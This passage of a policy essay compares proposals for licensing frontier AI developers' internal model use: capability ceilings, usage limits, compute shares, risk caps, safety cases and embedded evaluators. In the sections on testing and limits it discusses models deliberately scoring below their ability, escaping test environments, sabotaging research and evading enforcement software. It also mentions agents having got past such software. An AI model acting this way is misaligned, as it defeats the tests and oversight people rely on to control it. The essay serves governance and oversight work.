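AI developers have nothing comparable. Nobody can calculate the yearly probability that a model will break out of a test environment, or tell whether a change has raised it by more than a minimal amount. Developers could begin a safety report by analyzing past incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion, but those wouldn't cover everything that could happen. They also can't reliably predict what a training run will produce. An AI envelope therefore has to depend on tests of the finished version, and those tests can fail in several ways.

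#### A jump between tests

The calculation above assumes steady improvement, but a single training run could add more than 5 points. Brinton estimated that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points in 2026, on the company's version of the index. If a regulator had approved only the public versions and allowed 5 points of headroom, Anthropic would have been at or over the ceiling for much of the period he studied.

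More frequent tests help with gradual gains in capability, but for sudden gains it is better to test every new version before staff can use it. A jump could still happen inside the company, but staff could not use the model until someone had tested it. The risks of theft and of accidents during the tests would remain.

Testing every version also takes time. A developer that updates its model weekly couldn't have each version examined for as long as METR examined Claude Opus 5.5. It could instead run short automated tests on each version and have outsiders do a deeper examination every few months. The short tests would measure most capabilities reasonably well but, like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, could miss rare failures.

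#### A model that scores below its ability

Developers normally want high test scores to show customers, but a capability ceiling gives them a reason to want low ones, because a high score would stop their work. A developer could lower the score without lying, by writing poor instructions for the test or giving the model little time. The model might also do badly on purpose, and checks for this, such as Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, are weakest against a model that is good at hiding what it does.

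A regulator has some defenses against a model that underperforms on tests. Outside testers could train a copy of the model on the tested tasks, which can bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't. They could also compare the model's test scores with its performance in the company's own work. If a model fails a programming test but the company's engineers rely on it every day for harder programs, something is wrong with the test. Developers already have the necessary records, and METR used such internal data in its examination of Anthropic. A company whose model also underperformed at work would be harder to catch, but it would get less out of the model.

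A wider safety margin allows for this too, if the regulator can roughly estimate the error. If tests can understate a model by 3 points instead of 1, the usable headroom at today's pace falls from 3.6 points to 1.6, which lasts 39 days. Nobody can say with confidence that 3 points would be enough against deliberate underperformance. A wider margin also slows honest developers with harmless models.

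#### Tests with no room left

A ceiling is useless if the tests can't measure capabilities that high. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and one model can do 95 percent of them while its successor can do 98 percent. If each model is tested once, the weaker one will match or beat the stronger about one time in six by chance, so an inspector could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

But the difference could be large in practice. If a job has 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the job 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 98 percent per step, it completes the job 67 percent of the time. The successor would finish nearly twice as many of the long jobs that make up automated research.

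The index combines many tests, which delays this problem but doesn't remove it if the best models do well on all of them. To address this, the license could expire when a model passes, say, 90 percent of the tasks in a test that the ceiling depends on. The developer would then have to propose a harder test and get the regulator to approve it. This would give developers a reason to pay for new tests before models reach that threshold on the old ones. But hard problems are expensive to write and check, and they become more expensive as models overtake the people who write them.

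### Limits on what a model may do

Capability is so hard to measure that some of the limits should not depend on it. An inspector can confirm that a model has no permission to start a training run without knowing how capable it is. The license could cap how many copies of a model run, how much computation they use for experiments, and how long they work before a person reviews the results. It could also forbid any model from approving changes to its own safeguards or to its successor's training data. These limits resemble the technical specifications in a nuclear license, which the operator can't change on its own.

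Such limits would also bind a model that scored below its ability, since the permission settings don't depend on test scores. They would apply immediately after a jump in capability, before anyone had measured it.

The weakness of preset limits is that a better model can do more with the same permissions. For example, a more capable successor with the same amount of computation for experiments will choose better ones. A person who reviews a strong model's work may also understand less of it than the rule depends on. Limits on use are also only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents got past such software in July.

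Companies would probably object most to these limits, because automated research is valuable to them when it uses many copies of a model and few people. Relying on capability ceilings alone would interfere less with daily work, but the regulator would then depend on the least trustworthy measurements in the scheme. A cautious license would use both kinds of limit and let the developer accept a stricter one in exchange for loosening the other. For example, a developer that kept its model away from training systems could have a higher capability ceiling.

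### When case-by-case review is better

Both the FDA and the NRC begin with an ordinary review. The FDA reviews a change plan together with the device it covers, and a nuclear plant operator needs a license before it can use the NRC's rule on changes. The first model under an AI licensing system would also need an ordinary review, because the regulator can't set sensible limits on changes to a model it has never examined.

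Case-by-case review is also better when a model changes in kind, because earlier evidence is of little use for judging a situation it didn't include. The FDA's concern about new patient populations and the NRC's criterion on new types of accidents both reflect this. For AI, the clearest examples are when a system starts adjusting its own weights as it works, is first allowed to start training runs, or is first used to oversee its successor. All three can happen without raising a benchmark score, so a capability ceiling could miss them.

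An envelope relies on the developer to classify its own changes, test honestly and stop on time. If the developer crosses a limit and keeps working, or if its logs don't match its test results, the regulator should withdraw the envelope and review each version until it understands why the problem occurred. The threat of that delay may do more than a fine to keep a developer honest, since case-by-case review of weekly checkpoints would halt much of its internal work.

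At ten times today's pace, the envelope in the example has no usable headroom, because the model could gain 4.1 points before the next test results arrived. Daily tests with same-day results would restore some of it. If testers couldn't work that fast, the regulator would have to make the company wait for a review of each version before use, or set a higher ceiling and rely mostly on the limits on use.

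## Proposals to license or limit internal use

An envelope binds a developer only if some law applies it before release. Proposals for such a law would regulate different things: the company, the place where it works, its computing power, its training runs, or the models its researchers may use. Several depend on distinguishing research from ordinary use, or safety work from work that makes models more capable, but a developer can often describe the same project either way.

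### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. It would apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computation, passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten companies in the United States would meet this threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change quickly.

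One proposal would regulate companies based on their spending on AI research. It leaves open what the duties should be, and they could be light or strict. A legislature could require a license, so that a company spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would need permission to continue, with conditions on security, internal use and reporting. The requirement would apply whether or not a given model was finished, released or large.

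Regulating companies rather than models is most useful for automated research. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law about models would have to say whether the successor is covered because of its ancestry, whether the answer changes if people did much of the work, and how to treat the successor's own successors. A law about companies covers all these cases. It can also address dangers that don't arise from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a secret training method.

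Regulators would not have to separate research from use, or safety from capability, to decide whether the law applies, although a condition such as "no use for AI research" would require those distinctions again. A company would be more likely to manipulate its accounts, for example by moving research to an affiliate, buying it from a contractor, or recording it as product engineering. The law would need to count all of these together, as tax authorities do with related companies. It should also avoid a revenue test like the FRONTIER Act's, which exempts developers without sales.

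A spending trigger would still miss a small company that had cheap methods or stolen weights. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke the license of a company with millions of customers over one internal model, so it would need smaller powers too, such as suspending internal use of that model alone.

### Licensing the activity and the premises

The European Union already licenses dangerous work that may never lead to a product. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the "contained use" of genetically modified microorganisms, which includes growing, storing and destroying them behind barriers. It applies to university laboratories as well as drug companies. Separate rules cover releasing modified organisms into the environment or selling them.

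The laboratory assesses the risk of its planned work and puts it in one of four classes:

| Class | Risk | What must happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The laboratory notifies the authority when it first uses the premises |
| 2 | Low | It notifies the authority of the work, and waits up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | It waits for written consent, due within 45 days at premises already cleared for that class and 90 days elsewhere |

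If the class is in doubt, the laboratory must apply the stricter protections unless it has enough evidence to convince the authority that weaker ones are sufficient. It must report accidents immediately. The authority carries out inspections and can suspend or end the work if new information changes the risk.

For AI, the premises could be a computing cluster, and the class could depend on what a model can do and what it can access. A weak model in a sealed test environment might be class 1, and an agent that can find unknown software flaws might be class 3. OpenAI would then have needed written consent for its July cyber tests, whether or not it meant to sell the model. The best models gain about 1.8 points on the Epoch index in 45 days at today's pace and would gain about 9.2 at five times that pace, so the longer waits would delay much more progress if research sped up.

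This design has no exemption for research and treats safety experiments like any others. Its requirements depend on class, and the developer makes the first classification. Microbiologists can start from lists of organisms known to cause disease, but an AI developer has only its tests, which it can run badly. "Premises" is also harder to define for a company that moves its work between data centers.

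Containment also protects better against a model escaping than against it speeding up AI research. A model without internet access can still design a better training method, and the researchers who read its answer can use that method anywhere. To limit this, the consent would have to restrict how the developer uses the model's output.

### The AI Futures Project's options

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't specify a method. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States alone. It had worked them out in several days and called them tentative.

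#### A temporary halt

The simplest option is a pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any surplus idle. Companies couldn't use it for training, experiments or their own staff's use of a model, so inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of internal work. A company could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

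A halt this strict would also stop most safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow some, but someone would then have to decide which work counts as safety research. OpenAI gave safety work priority when it restarted internal workloads after the Hugging Face intrusion, but its new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

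Foreign competition is the more common objection. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and adopt American methods, so their progress would slow too. If China came close, the United States could resume. The essay also argues that racing ahead gains little while foreign governments can steal the results, and that time spent on security might widen the lead.

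These estimates come from a group that favors slowing down, and a year is short if setting up the rules takes most of it. A longer halt would need Chinese cooperation. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that a verification problem makes enforcing rules on frontier AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with civilian and military uses. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks auditors inside companies would be enough to police a domestic rule, but expects an international one to require monitoring equipment in data centers and a way to deal with chips that a country hides.

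#### Minimum shares of computation

Under the second option, a company could keep developing its models but would have to reserve most of its computing power for other uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70 percent goes to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

Auditors with wide access inside the company would check the shares. They would have to verify that customers were real, because a developer could pay a friendly company to generate training data with the developer's models and send it back. The proposal therefore bars developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

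The publishing rule avoids the need to define safety research. If a company uses the safety share to improve its models, it pays the whole cost and its competitors get the result for free, so it has little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, though a company could still publish results that help only someone who has its private code. Researchers might also avoid testing the company's newest methods, because publication would reveal them, and this would make their safety work less relevant. The essay suggests starting with a 5 percent share, allowing approved exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raising the share if it produces useful safety work.

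The shares also don't limit the absolute amount of research. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, after two years its 5 percent would equal 45 percent of its original total. The government would have to keep tightening the shares, and the essay recommends measuring internal models' capabilities to determine when.

#### Older models for AI research

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. At today's pace, a nine-month delay would leave researchers using models about 11 points behind the newest one on the Epoch index. If Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos Preview on the day it gave the model to its staff, the staff could not have used it for AI research until late November, more than five months after the public got a model of the same class.

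The AI Futures Project likes this reversal because society would encounter each model before it helped build the next one. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. But this option depends more than the others on identifying AI research. Auditors would have to read what staff asked a new model to do and decide whether the work counted. An engineer could ask for help with ordinary software and then use the answer in a training system. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. One way to avoid that judgment is to allow AI-assisted safety research only within the published share.

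If AI does not speed up research much, as some people expect, this rule would hinder developers little, because an old model would be nearly as useful in the laboratory as a new one. That view was reasonable until recently. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a large one. METR then found a speed-up of roughly two times at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes METR's finding that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

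That weakens the doubt but doesn't settle it. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is the top of Greenblatt's forecast, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. A cautious legislature could write the rule now and apply it only when measured progress passed a set rate. The AI Futures Project's own members disagree on whether to slow down aggressively today. All of them would start trials immediately, and all would slow down aggressively once AI can fully replace human software engineers, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

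#### A cap on assessed risk

The project would prefer to limit risk directly, if governments could run such a system well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much danger a company's plans posed over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a maximum. It could do so by working more slowly, choosing a safer design, paying for more monitoring, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

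The essay's illustrative cap is a 1 percent risk per month of catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total chance of disaster would be about 42 percent. This is close to the essay's target of 40 percent, down from an assumed 75 percent with no limits. But 18 months is the essay's assumption for how long the dangerous transition would last at full speed. If the cap stretched the transition to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent, and the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. For comparison, the essay cites American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

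The numbers are so high because the project thinks the danger is high and doesn't expect the United States to be able to remove it alone. Applying them would depend heavily on judgment, since nobody can measure a 1 percent monthly risk of something that has never happened. Westover's objection that no one yet knows how to make a convincing safety case applies fully here. Companies would press assessors for low estimates. Assessors would still need to recognize automated AI research, but they wouldn't need to separate safety from capability work, because they would judge the danger of both.

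A cap based on judgment also gives a government more room for abuse. The AI Futures Project concedes that officials could use biased assessments to punish a company they disliked, and that the company would struggle to prove it. A cap on compute share is harder to abuse because it is the same for every company and records would show a breach. The fear of abuse has some basis, since ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complains that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on criteria it hasn't specified. De Mooy wants the federal review to include written reasons and a right of appeal. These would help, but an expert's estimate of an unprecedented risk would still be hard to challenge in court.

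### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This duty would start earlier than internal use. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, though OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

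Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is normally about deploying a system. A safety case for training has to be different because the finished model doesn't exist yet. It can rest only on arguments that the training won't reward bad behavior, that the model can't escape, and that monitors would detect an attempt.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument for a training run, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, OpenAI follows a plan to pause every affected run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report by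 卜, describes these measures and says OpenAI was already putting them into practice.

The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the test in June, because OpenAI's staff answered the ExploitGym alert and saw no need to stop. The dissenting report might have helped more, because its author has no stake in finishing the run and would have had a reason to ask what earlier alerts meant.

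Because the trigger is a training run, nobody has to decide when research becomes use or whether a run serves safety or capability. But a developer could argue that a run isn't "frontier", or get its gains from a method other than reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model trained under a good safety case could later do work that the case didn't cover, which OpenAI's separate review before internal use would have to address.

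In all of this, the company gives itself permission. A law could turn the process into a license by requiring the company to send the safety case and the dissenting report to a regulator, and by giving the regulator a veto alongside the executives'. The dissenting report would especially help a small agency by showing officials where to look.

OpenAI has since proposed a series of capability thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet set the threshold or explain how to pass. Shared thresholds would at least address OpenAI's complaint that a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals.

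### Evaluators inside the company

Every design so far needs someone who can see what happens inside a developer. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge with "employee-like access". The two companies' actions since then differ considerably.

#### Anthropic

By October 15, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

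This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it redacted nothing. Other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

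METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic began before the September pledge and wasn't part of this program, but it suggests what good access can achieve. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models hadn't reached the point where AI would double the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Rodriguez explains that by the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft and to monitor everything in its own AI development. METR had no power to require these measures, though it could tell the public that the threshold might already have been crossed.

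#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's existing tests may have missed. Apollo Research, with a team of six, will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether any tried to during internal use. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord.

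These investigations are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

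Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce can't publish its results on models OpenAI uses only internally, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. These two limits matter most for unreleased models. He still welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

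Employees may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October for mishandling sensitive information, and the researchers warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly. The company says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Either way, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff need them to feel safe talking.

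#### Secrets and independence

In principle, evaluators can look at all of a company's work, so they don't need to distinguish research from use, or safety work from capability work. But their contracts can reintroduce those distinctions by limiting what they examine. A company can steer an evaluator by choosing the scope, the approved staff and the redactions, and can hold awkward discussions out of the evaluator's sight.

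Companies have secrets worth protecting, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's study. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But these risks are a stronger argument against publishing all the evidence than against letting anyone outside the company see it. Officials with a legal duty of secrecy could see all of it while the public saw a redacted version.

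The evaluators' independence is harder to secure by contract, because the companies choose them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that displeases a company might not be invited back. OpenAI had even considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, Zvi notes, citing The Information. A license could remove this dependence by requiring companies to give access and letting the regulator assign the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, each company would still hire its own assessor.

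### The designs compared

The table treats the first six designs as laws, with the powers their descriptions imply, and the last two as companies now practice them.

| Design | Coverage before internal use | Visibility | Timing | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company license | Yes, above a level of spending | Whatever the conditions require | Lasting duties; separate decisions only if conditions require them | Yes, if the law allows suspension |
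| Contained-use license | Yes, including tests | Notified sites and work, plus inspections | Consent within 45 or 90 days for riskier work | Yes |
| Temporary halt | Yes | Auditors check that all computing power in use serves customers | Immediate | Yes, for all models |
| Compute shares | Limits the amount of internal work, not the model | Auditors see how the company divides its computing power | Continuous, with no review of each model | Partial |
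| Nine-month rule | Only for AI research | Auditors read records of use | A fixed delay | Only for research with newer models |
| Risk cap | Yes | Assessors with the access of employees | Estimates made in advance for each period | Yes, above the cap |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Yes, from reinforcement learning | OpenAI's leaders and auditors | Before a run starts or continues | OpenAI's leaders only |
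| Embedded evaluators | No legal duty | Wide at Anthropic, narrow at OpenAI | During development, but reports can come months later | None |

### Who would do the checking

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models, and governments employ very few of them. The federal testing center reportedly has a budget of $10 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and even its team at Anthropic looks small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement with the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Krell replied that those banks get whole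 teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

The shortage affects some designs more than others. Checking that 70 percent of a company's chips serve customers requires accountants and engineers, while estimating its monthly risk of catastrophe requires some of the scarcest experts in the world. A government that wanted to act soon could start with the first kind of rule and train people for the second. Evaluators could also use AI to read the records, though METR's investigators found AI agents to be unreliable assistants during their work at OpenAI.

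Another proposal is to have the industry fund its own regulator. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organization that every frontier developer would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal its decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such an organization. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

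A body funded by developers could pay salaries that attract the people it needs, and it could change its rules faster than Congress can change the law. Critics fear that the companies would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. According to Lawfare, careful design can limit both risks. The leading developers might well favor rules that were easy for them and expensive for newcomers, so the supervising agency would need enough experts of its own to recognize such rules.
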